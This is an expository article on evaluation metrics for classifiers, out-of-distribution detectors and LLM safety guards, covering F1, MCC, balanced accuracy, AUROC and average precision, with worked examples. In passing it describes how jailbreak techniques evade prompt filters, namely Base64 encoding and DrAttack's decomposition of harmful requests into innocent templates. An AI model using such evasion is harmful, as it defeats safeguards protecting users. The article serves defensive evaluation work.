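# Evaluation metrics for classifier robustness and out-of-distribution detection

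## Classifiers, thresholds and unfamiliar data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs, or messages to a chatbot into harmful and harmless. Evaluation metrics measure how well it does this. Two of the many metrics in use can easily rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders, partly because classifiers can make more than one kind of error, and partly because the inputs a classifier receives in use seldom match the data its developers used to train and test it. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to identify unfamiliar kinds of input before the classifier assigns them to a class where they don't belong.

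Most of the examples below come from image classifiers, the subject of most research on unfamiliar inputs, and from guards, which screen the inputs or outputs of a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot).

### From score to decision

Most classifiers produce a score, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha et al., 2026) presents a prompt filter that works this way. A small language model first converts the prompt into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A second, much simpler model then uses the vector to compute the probability that the prompt is harmful. In the simplest version, logistic regression, this model multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts z to a probability with the formula p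 = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A large positive z gives a probability near 1, and a large negative z gives one near 0. The filter then blocks the prompt if p is at or above a set threshold and lets it through otherwise.

Ahmed and colleagues set the default threshold at 0.25 based on validation results. Lowering it to 0.03 blocks more prompts, including harmless ones, while raising it to 0.50 blocks fewer harmless prompts but misses more harmful ones. Changing the threshold changes the operating point, the pair of error rates that a given threshold produces, but not the scores. One threshold does not suit every kind of input. The default was sufficient for prompts with a harmful request hidden in an encoding, but Ahmed and colleagues had to lower it to 0.03 for DrAttack, a technique that takes a harmful request apart and reassembles it inside an innocent-looking template, because the scores of those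 prompts followed a different distribution.

The rule can also be more complex than a single cut-off. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that reads a chatbot's answer and computes, at each token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It flags the answer if this probability reaches a high threshold at one token or a lower threshold at two tokens in a row, and it never removes a flag. Rules that average over a long stretch of text do well on benchmarks with long harmful answers, but the averaging makes them miss short ones. Most test sets contain few short harmful answers, so these misses barely lower the overall F1, a summary score defined in the next section. An evaluation therefore has to test the rule as well as the model.

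### The four outcomes

The positive class is the one a detector is meant to flag, so for a harm filter, the harmful prompts are the positives. Every decision has one of four outcomes, and a confusion matrix is a table that counts each outcome. The one below is for the running example, an invented filter for harmful prompts with an invented test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
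|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Benign prompts | 50 false positives (FP) | 950 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |
| Total | 950 | 1,050 | 2,000 |

Five ratios follow from these counts. Four describe the filter's performance. Prevalence describes only the test set.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning here | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 |
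| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of benign prompts that the filter blocks | 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of blocked prompts that are harmful | 900 / 950 = 0.947 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | Share of all decisions that are right | 1,850 / 2,000 = 0.925 |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all | Share of all prompts that are harmful | 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.50 |

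Recall uses only the row of harmful prompts and the false positive rate only the row of benign ones. Someone could add ten thousand more benign prompts of the same sort to the test, and neither figure would be expected to move. Precision mixes the two rows, so it depends on how many prompts there are of each kind. If π stands for the prevalence, the dependence is:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

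Suppose the invented filter is deployed where only 1% of prompts are harmful. Of 10,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 90 of them. It also blocks 495 of the 9,900 benign prompts, or 5%. The filter has not changed, but its precision is now 90 / 585, or 0.154, so about five of every six blocked prompts are harmless. Its accuracy has risen from 0.925 to 0.950, although a filter that blocked nothing would have an accuracy of 0.99.

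Low prevalence has the same effect on real guards. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports tests on 6,998 prompt-response pairs, of which 3.56% were harmful. Classifiers with extra training on this kind of data had a precision between 0.46 and 0.49 when given only the prompt, so more than half of what they blocked was safe. Adding the response raised precision to between 0.58 and 0.64. The comparison may slightly understate how well prompt filters can perform, since none of the classifiers had trained on prompts alone. Small differences in the false positive rate also matter a good deal at low prevalence. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) compared their Polish-language guard with a rival of the same size on real user prompts. Their guard had a false positive rate of 0.63% and a precision of 77.65%, compared with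 4.70% and 31.55% for the rival.

Many test sets err in the other direction and consist almost entirely of harmful text. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 8B, an openly available guard model, on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. It blocked 4,241 of the harmful prompts and 29 of the harmless ones, which gives a recall of 0.736, a false positive rate of 0.048 and a precision of 0.993. Its recall is much worse than the invented filter's and its false positive rate is nearly the same, yet its precision is higher because about 91% of the test prompts were harmful. With the same two error rates and equal numbers of each kind, precision would be 0.938, and at a prevalence of 1% it would be about 0.13. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues infer from their figures that almost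 nothing the guards block is harmless, which is true of this test set but would be false of most live traffic. Accuracy is also a poor guide, since the guard scores 0.756 and blocking every prompt would score 0.906. The false positive rate is more reliable here, though it could well be lower on everyday prompts, because the 600 harmless prompts lean towards text that superficially resembles a violation.

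Moving a classifier's threshold usually trades recall against precision. An early version of Bielik Guard flagged talk of crime too readily, so Wróbel and colleagues recalibrated the crime threshold. For the smaller of their two models, precision on user prompts rose from 67.27% to 77.65%, while recall on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 toxic Polish prompts, fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. Gadzi Język is also poorly suited to fitting thresholds, because 97% of its prompts concern crime and hardly any are safe. When Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) fitted their own classifier's thresholds on it in *Baszta*, the classifier flagged crime in every safe text, since the data had almost no negatives to count against false alarms.

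### Two ways for data to change

So far, we have assumed that the classifier receives the kind of data it was trained on. Such inputs are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user uploading a selfie to a food classifier. The classifier can only output names of dishes, so it will label the face as a dish unless something prevents it.

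Robustness and OOD detection are different goals, though people often confuse them. A robust classifier keeps giving the right answer when the data change. OOD detection means detecting the change, so that the system can decline to answer or refer the input to a person. The selfie has no right answer among the classes, so only detection helps. A badly lit photograph of a pizza does have one, and a robust classifier would still label it pizza.

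*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) illustrates the distinction between two kinds of shift with a vision system that has learned to recognise cars by day. Covariate shift occurs if the system then has to work at night, when the cars look different but are still cars. Semantic shift occurs if it encounters a bicycle, a class that its training did not include.

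*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change between training and test in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the distribution of correct labels for a given input, stays the same. Researchers agree less on a formula for semantic shift. Wang and colleagues at one point define it as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed, but this does not fit their bicycle example very well, since a picture of a bicycle is also a new kind of input. Yang and colleagues treat it as a change in the distribution of labels, P(Y), and observe that this also changes P(X). From here on, semantic shift means the appearance of classes not seen in training, which is the working definition in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

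Text can also change in appearance while keeping its meaning. Ahmed and colleagues report that when a harmful request is written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, its embedding resembles that of benign text. Their filter therefore decodes such passages before computing the embedding. This is a step towards robustness, but it doesn't involve judging whether the prompt is of an unfamiliar kind.

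An OOD detector works like the prompt filter. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, a function scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the detector declares the input OOD if the score reaches a threshold. The confusion matrix and its ratios therefore still apply, but papers differ on which class counts as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts OOD inputs as positives, which fits the idea that a detector flags anomalies. A false positive is then a familiar input flagged as OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual measures with ID inputs as positives, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the system accepts as familiar.

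Robustness and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can conflict. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurry picture of a dog should still be classified as a dog, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found this mistake to be common. Many detectors meant to find new classes rely largely on changes in the images' appearance. They do well when the unfamiliar images look very different from the training data, but their performance drops significantly when the test includes familiar classes in an altered style. Wang and colleagues still see a use for flagging a night-time scene, because a car recogniser will probably do worse there. Whether such inputs should count as OOD is disputed, and the section on OOD test sets returns to this question.

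Unfamiliar inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. They are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly do not. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, has ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. For a classifier trained on it, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD because it belongs to none of the ten classes but is still a small photograph of an object. A handwritten digit is far-OOD because its content and basic image properties are both different. The distinction is harder to draw for ImageNet, whose thousand classes cover so much that similarity of meaning is a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the unfamiliar datasets for ImageNet by how difficult they were for the detectors available at the time, so "near" mostly reflects difficulty for those detectors rather than resemblance to the training data.

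### What one may ask of a classifier

The confusion matrix for the invented filter shows how good its decisions are at the current threshold, which recall, precision, accuracy and F1 measure. It does not show how well the scores rank prompts, that is, how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a benign one. AUROC usually measures this ranking, which depends on the scores at all thresholds together. The matrix also does not show how the filter would perform under a chosen limit on errors. If the operator can tolerate blocking only one benign prompt in a hundred, the current threshold is too low, because it blocks five. Finding the recall at a higher threshold requires a fresh count.

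Testing on two thousand prompts from the same sources as the training data cannot establish whether the results carry over to other data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a more demanding test for classifiers of malicious prompts, which trains a classifier on all but one of 18 datasets (about 105,000 prompts in total), tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Evaluators can also examine the embeddings to see whether harmful and benign prompts form separate groups. Where they overlap, as Base64 requests and benign text do in Reflex-Guard without the decoding step, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

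## F1 and other scores at a single threshold

Once a classifier has a threshold, its results on a test set come down to the four counts in the confusion matrix. F1 combines three of them into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The invented filter has 900 true positives, 50 false positives and 100 false negatives, so its F1 is 1,800 / 1,950, or 0.923. F1 is also the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall), which gives the same result.

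### Why a harmonic mean

The harmonic mean of two numbers stays close to the smaller one. If 1% of prompts are harmful and a filter blocks every prompt, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.01. The ordinary average of the two is 0.505, which makes a useless filter look mediocre, while the harmonic mean is 0.020.

F1 comes from research on document search. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, traces it to a textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen, whose derivation starts from the rate at which a user would trade recall for precision. In F1 that rate depends on the current values of both, because a small gain in precision raises F1 (recall / precision)² times as much as an equal gain in recall. When 1% of prompts are harmful, the invented filter has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.154, so an extra point of precision raises F1 about 34 times as much as an extra point of recall.

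F-beta is a more general version that lets the evaluator shift this balance:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

Fβ with β = 1 is F1. With β = 2, a missed positive counts four times as much as a false alarm, and with β = 0.5 it counts a quarter as much. At 1% prevalence the filter scores 0.457 on F2, 0.263 on F1 and 0.184 on F0.5, because its recall is far better than its precision. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, note that the weight must be based on what the errors mean in the application, not on the data. However, Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, describe equal weighting as a near universal practice.

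### One filter, three test sets

In the table below, the filter's recall stays at 0.90 and its false positive rate at 0.05, and only the mix of prompts changes. The table includes two alternatives to F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign prompts that the filter allows. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the filter's decisions, both coded as 0 or 1.

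| | 50% harmful | 1% harmful | 90% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and benign prompts | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 99,000 | 9,000 and 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.154 | 0.994 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.263 | 0.945 |
| F1 for blocking everything | 0.667 | 0.020 | 0.947 |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

F1 drops sharply in the middle column because the 4,950 false positives outnumber the 900 true positives. In the last column, the filter has a slightly lower F1 than a rule that blocks every prompt. That rule has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π) on any dataset with that prevalence.

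This can also happen with real test sets. In a test by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, where about 91% of the prompts were harmful, Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 0.846 by their counts. Blocking everything would have scored 0.951. The guard still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts rather well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.844, against 0.5 for blocking everything. An F1 on mostly positive data means little unless it is compared with the F1 from labeling everything positive.

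### Four objections to F1

F1 does not count **true negatives**. Yao and Shepperd show this with two confusion matrices, each with five true positives, five false positives and five false negatives. One has five true negatives and the other has 85. F1 is 0.5 for both, while MCC is 0 for the first, which is no better than chance, and about 0.44 for the second. The usual reply, which Hand and colleagues accept, is that true negatives deserve no credit in document search, where a system correctly leaves out an enormous number of irrelevant pages. Yao and Shepperd answer that their own field, predicting faulty software components, is different because correctly identifying a sound component saves testing.

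The illustration also compares two test sets of different sizes. On a single test set, each lost true negative becomes a false positive, which F1 does count. A third matrix from Yao and Shepperd is stronger evidence against F1 because it has the same ten positives and ten negatives as the first. It contains six true positives, seven false positives, four false negatives and three true negatives. That is worse than guessing, with an MCC of about −0.10, yet its F1 rises to 0.52.

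Yao and Shepperd collected 4,017 comparisons between classifiers from eight published studies that reported both F1 and MCC. In 23% of the comparisons, the two measures ranked the classifiers in opposite orders. Yao and Shepperd count this against F1 because they consider MCC the sounder measure, but the figure alone shows only that the two measures often disagree.

The dependence on prevalence is partly a merit. Users will notice when five of every six blocked prompts are harmless, and a measure that stays at 0.925 does not reflect this. Cao, Chicco and Hoffman (2020), in *The MCC-F1 curve*, give an example with ten true positives, no false negatives, 30 false positives and 60 true negatives. Three quarters of the flagged cases are wrong, yet balanced accuracy is 0.83, while F1 is 0.40.

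The trouble starts when someone compares F1 across test sets with different mixes, or tests on a mix unlike the one in use. Recall and the false positive rate are enough to repair this, since together they give F1 at any prevalence:

F1 = 2π × recall / (π + π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, also points out that recall for each class can be used to estimate precision under a new mix of classes, but the old precision cannot be used to estimate the new recall. This estimate of precision assumes that only the mix has changed, and that harmful prompts in the new data are no harder to recognise than before.

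F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If benign prompts are the positive class, the filter's F1 at 1% prevalence is 0.974 instead of 0.263, for the same decisions. Powers gives an example from software that labels words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun has an F1 of 0.947 for nouns but never finds a verb. According to Powers, developers raised their scores by replacing a statistical method with this sort of guess.

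F1's asymmetry between the classes does little harm when the class of interest is obvious and rare, but it is harder to defend when both kinds of error are serious. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, cite the use of F1 to evaluate the classification of tumours as benign or malignant. In out-of-distribution detection, papers disagree on which class is positive, so an F1 score can't be interpreted unless the paper states which class it used.

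F1 depends on both a model's scores and the chosen threshold, so a good model with a badly chosen threshold can score lower than a worse model. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports a test on 100,000 artificial examples with few positives. The best F1 among the classifiers was 58.0% before threshold adjustment and 67.5% afterwards, the highest value possible on that data. This is one dataset, built for teaching, but the gap is as large as many that papers present as progress. One argument for F1 is that a filter in use has a single threshold, and its users experience its decisions rather than its ranking. Precision-recall curves instead show performance across all thresholds.

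### The threshold that maximises F1

Lipton and colleagues proved that if a classifier's scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 30% of the inputs with a score of 0.3 are positive.

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of actual positives plus the number of flagged inputs. Flagging one more input with probability s of being positive adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2s to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1, so flagging inputs in descending order of s improves F1 until s falls to F1 / 2.

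Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5, and it can be very low for a rare class that is hard to recognise. If the best achievable F1 is 0.20, the rule flags anything with a probability above 0.10, including inputs that are almost nine times as likely to be negative as positive. A classifier with no information gives every input the same score π, which is always above half of 2π / (1 + π), so flagging everything maximises its F1, though few operators would want that.

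Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they assigned subject headings to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. They set each heading's threshold to maximise its own F1. Several very rare headings, including "Platypus", then appeared on more than a third of the test articles. The best F1 for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002. The problem barely affected the average over all headings.

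Another odd consequence of the rule is that the decision on one input depends on the others in its batch. An input with a probability of 0.1 may be worth flagging if it has the highest score in the batch. But if the batch is large and all the other inputs have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the same input is not flagged.

People often choose the threshold by trying values on labelled data, which is unreliable when positives are scarce. Lipton and colleagues analysed a classifier whose scores are pure noise. The best policy is to flag every input, but a threshold that flags only the top-scoring one may do better on the sample by luck. More data does not make this less likely until the sample exceeds (1 − π) / π², which is about 9,900 examples at a prevalence π of 1% and almost a million at 0.1%. Lin and Lin, in *On the Thresholding Strategy for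 Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification*, also describe thresholds for rare labels that overfit the tuning data and fail on new data.

### Averaging F1 over classes

When there are more than two classes, or two that both matter, evaluators often calculate F1 for each class and average the results to get macro-F1. Micro-F1 is a single F1 calculated from the pooled counts of all classes. It equals accuracy when every input has exactly one true label and one predicted label.

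Macro-F1 has two definitions. One averages the F1 values of the classes. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the invented filter at 1% prevalence, the first gives 0.618 and the second 0.710. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the second is never lower and that the gap can approach 0.5. In one of its examples, a classifier gets 200 of 10,200 inputs right. It assigns almost all inputs to one class, so each class has a value of 1 for either precision or recall and a value near 0.01 for the other. The first definition gives 0.02 and the second 0.505. The two can also rank classifiers differently. Opitz and Burst recommend the average of F1 values and ask researchers to at least state which definition they used. Opitz later found a team that had entered a competition without knowing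 that the organisers used the other formula.

Macro-F1 treats classes only roughly equally, despite its reputation for doing so. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels, one that applies to half of the inputs and another that applies to a tenth. Assigning both labels to every input gives F1 scores of 0.67 on the common label and 0.18 on the rare one, an average of 0.42. Perfect performance on the rare label would raise the average to 0.84, compared with 0.59 for perfect performance on the common label.

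Weighted F1 instead weights each class's F1 by its prevalence. At 1% prevalence the filter scores 0.967, because the harmful class has little weight in the average. An extra mistake can even raise the score. A filter that blocks all of ten harmful and ten benign prompts has a weighted F1 of 0.333. If there is an eleventh harmful prompt and the filter wrongly allows it, the score rises to 0.338. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

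### MCC, balanced accuracy and Youden's J

The formulas for the remaining measures are:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2

Youden's J = recall − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

MCC and J both run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. J and balanced accuracy always rank classifiers in the same order, and neither depends on prevalence, because each uses only rates within a class. MCC does depend on prevalence. In Powers's account, its size is the geometric mean of J and a counterpart of J built from the columns of the confusion matrix. This counterpart is precision plus the share of allowed prompts that are benign, minus 1. When the share of harmful prompts falls from 50% to 1%, the filter's J stays at 0.85, but the counterpart drops from 0.85 to 0.15, which lowers MCC to 0.36.

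Opitz compared the common measures on five properties. One is whether a measure can treat errors on different classes differently, and only accuracy cannot. The table gives the other four properties, where n is the number of classes.

| Measure | An extra error never raises it | Plain average over classes | Independent of prevalence | Known ceiling for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No | No |
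| Balanced accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/n |
| Macro-F1 (average of F1 values) | Yes | Yes | No | 1/n |
| Macro-F1 (F1 of averages) | Yes | No | No | 1/n |
| Weighted F1 | No | No | No | No |
| MCC | No | No | No | 0 |

Balanced accuracy, which Opitz calls macro recall, is the only metric in the table with all of the properties. MCC's failure in the first column is limited to problems with three or more classes, since an extra error can never raise MCC when there are only two. Opitz notes that the table doesn't settle which metric is best. Independence from prevalence is useful if the mix of classes in deployment is unknown, but it is a drawback if the mix is known and the number of false alarms matters.

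Even balanced accuracy can hide large differences in recall between classes. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition that used it to rank systems for classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two joint winners had a recall of 87.8% on one class and 51.4% on another. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, and its recalls ranged from 64.0% to 69.8%. Someone who needed dependable results on every class might well prefer it. Opitz also reviewed 42 overview papers for classification competitions and found that 23.8% gave a formula for the measure they used, while 73.8% either gave no argument for choosing it or appealed to custom.

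### Choosing a judge for language models

The strongest recent argument for balanced accuracy is about choosing a language model to judge other models' answers. Developers often use such a judge to label each answer, for example as violating a policy or not, and then compare the models by their share of answers labeled as violations. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) ask which measure would pick the best judge for this purpose.

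If a model's true share of violations is x, the judge will on average report

y = recall × x + FPR × (1 − x)

If two models' true shares differ by Δx, their measured shares will therefore differ by (recall − FPR) × Δx, which is J × Δx. Suppose the invented filter is used to judge two models with true shares of 2% and 6%. It reports 6.7% and 10.1%. Both figures are far too high, but the difference between them is 3.4 points, or 85% of the true difference. This ratio equals J, and it can't be calculated from F1 alone.

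In one of Collot and colleagues' two cases, violations made up 8.3% of the labelled answers. Judge A had a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.15, while Judge B had 0.57 and 0.08. F1, macro-F1 and accuracy were higher for B, but balanced accuracy was higher for A, at 0.81 to 0.75. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the best judge was the one that best ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. These margins probably overstate the benefit in practice, because the simulation drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1. Half of the judges were therefore worse than guessing, and F1 is poor at excluding them.

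The argument also leaves out sampling noise. In the other case, with violations at 20%, judge A had a recall of 0.25 and a false positive rate of 0.025, and judge B had a recall of 0.20 and no false positives. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because its J is 0.225, against 0.20 for B. If two models had true violation rates of 20% and 25%, A would flag about 7.0% and 8.1% of their answers, and B would flag 4.0% and 5.0%. A's gap is slightly wider, but its rates also vary more from sample to sample, and telling the two models apart with the same confidence would take about 29% more answers with A than with B. B has the higher MCC, at 0.41 against 0.35. At a fixed prevalence, MCC is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts, and that ratio roughly determines whether a small difference between models can be detected. In the first case, the two judges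 have nearly the same MCC, at 0.43 and 0.42.

So J is the right measure of how much of a true difference between models remains after the judge's errors, and MCC, calculated at a realistic prevalence, is the better guide when answers are limited and the differences are small. Both assume, as Collot and colleagues state, that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. A judge that favours answers from its own model family violates this assumption, and no measure computed on pooled data will reveal the bias.

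### When F1 is the right choice

Powers argues that there is always a better measure than F1, but concedes that F1 is not unreasonable when only one class is of interest. Many detectors fit that case. F1 is suitable for comparing two prompt filters on the same test set if harmful prompts are as common in the test set as in deployment, each filter runs at the threshold it will use in deployment, and missing a harmful prompt is about as bad as blocking a benign one. If one error is worse than the other, F-beta or an explicit weight for each error is more suitable. If the operator has a fixed limit on false alarms, recall within that limit is more relevant.

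Outside those conditions, the best-ranked classifier can depend on the measure. Hand and colleagues ranked four standard classifiers on two datasets by ten measures, all at a single threshold, and the order changed radically from one measure to another. They also point out that F1, unlike precision or recall, is not the probability of any event, so an F1 of 0.8 has no plain meaning by itself. Lipton and colleagues note that reporting precision and recall separately is more informative than reporting F1 alone. The four counts are more informative still, because readers can use them to calculate all of these measures and recalculate them for a different prevalence.

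## How well a classifier ranks: AUROC and precision-recall curves

F1 and its alternatives evaluate the decisions made at one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, measures how well the scores behind those decisions rank the inputs. The term "receiver operating characteristic" comes from the radar engineers who developed the curve during the Second World War.

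### From six scores to a curve

Suppose a filter scores three harmful and three benign prompts. We draw the ROC curve by starting with a threshold above the highest score, lowering it past one prompt at a time, and recording the true positive rate and false positive rate at each step. We use the last column of the table later.

| Threshold | Prompt newly flagged | Recall (TPR) | FPR | Precision |
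|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | None | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 0.95 | Harmful | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | Benign | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.60 | Harmful | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.45 | Benign | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.30 | Harmful | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| 0.05 | Benign | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The curve plots recall (vertical) against the false positive rate (horizontal). Each harmful prompt moves it up by a third, and each benign prompt moves it right by a third. Every step to the right adds a strip of width 1/3 to the area under the curve. The strips have heights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the area is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1), or 0.667.

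The height of a strip is the share of harmful prompts scoring higher than the benign prompt that produces the step. The total area of the strips is therefore the share of harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. The harmful prompt at 0.95 outscores all three benign prompts, the one at 0.60 outscores two, and the one at 0.30 outscores one, so six of the nine pairs are ranked correctly. The same holds for any dataset, so AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. If a positive and a negative have the same score, the threshold passes both at once, the curve moves diagonally, and the pair counts as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

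If a filter outputs only decisions, its ROC curve has a single point between the two corners. For the invented filter, that point is (0.05, 0.90). The area under the straight lines joining it to the corners is 0.925, which is the filter's balanced accuracy.

### What AUROC does not depend on

Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on prevalence, so AUROC stays the same when only the mix of classes changes. If the example had a hundred copies of each benign prompt, AUROC would still be 0.667.

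Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, tested how much changes in prevalence affect the ranking of models under different measures. Li took records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and resampled them into 156 datasets in which between 8% and 83% had reoffended, and ranked five models and a random guesser on each. The ranking by AUROC changed least. The rank of one model, a gradient boosting machine, had a variance of 0.27 under AUROC, 0.59 under MCC and 1.26 under F1. The comparison somewhat favours AUROC, because Li kept the threshold at 0.5 for the other measures, while an operator would probably adjust it as prevalence changed.

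AUROC also stays the same if a formula changes all the scores but preserves their order. Reflex-Guard, the prompt filter described earlier, has the same AUROC whether prompts are ranked by the total z or by the probability p. Dividing all six scores in the example by ten would also leave AUROC at 0.667, but a filter with a threshold of 0.25 would then block nothing. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) counts independence from threshold and from scale as advantages of AUROC. But they also mean that AUROC doesn't help choose a threshold, and a classifier with a high AUROC can still have low recall under a strict limit on false positives. Independence from scale also requires the same formula for all inputs. If scores run higher on one dataset than on another, pooling the two can change AUROC, a problem that comes up again with left-out datasets.

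### The best possible curve

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result that determines the best possible ROC curve. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to OOD detection, with OOD inputs as the positive class. The best possible score for an input x is the likelihood ratio p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x), which compares how probable x is among OOD inputs with how probable it is among in-distribution inputs. At every false positive rate, thresholding this ratio flags the largest achievable share of OOD inputs, so no other score has a higher AUROC.

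A small invented example shows why. Suppose there are only three kinds of input:

| Kind of input | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Flagging a kind of input adds its share of ID inputs to the false positive rate and its share of OOD inputs to recall. If the false positive rate is capped at 0.10, flagging A gives a recall of 0.50, while flagging a third of B gives only 0.13. The best policy is to flag A first, then B, then C. The curve passes through (0.10, 0.50) and (0.40, 0.90), and its area is 0.805. A detector that uses only the kind of input cannot do better, because the two distributions overlap. The slopes of the three segments are the three likelihood ratios, so the curve gets flatter from left to right. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves*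 (2019) proves that the best curve always has this concave shape.

The true probability that a prompt is harmful rises with the likelihood ratio, so a model that computed this probability exactly would reach the ceiling. In OOD detection, however, p_OOD is hard to obtain, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out. p_OOD also depends on which unfamiliar inputs one has in mind, so a score can be optimal against one OOD dataset and poor against another.

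The likelihood ratio does not involve the classifier's labels or errors. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images, first by AUROC for OOD detection and then by how well they identified images on which the classifier did worse than an ideal one. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 for near-OOD data and 0.04 for far-OOD data. A high AUROC in OOD detection is therefore weak evidence that a method will find the classifier's avoidable errors.

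### Precision-recall curves and average precision

A precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall. The area under it is AUPR. The usual estimate is average precision, which multiplies the precision at each threshold by the increase in recall there and adds up the products:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Recall increases only when the threshold passes a positive, so without ties, average precision is the mean of the precision values at the positives. In the six-prompt example, these values are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and their mean is 0.756.

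Average precision does not interpolate between points on the precision-recall curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that any interpolation should not use straight lines. Suppose a filter flags ten harmful prompts and no benign ones at one threshold, and twenty of each at the next, so precision falls from 1 to 0.5. Halfway between, the filter would flag fifteen harmful and ten benign prompts, for a precision of 0.6. A straight line gives 0.75, which overstates the area under the curve.

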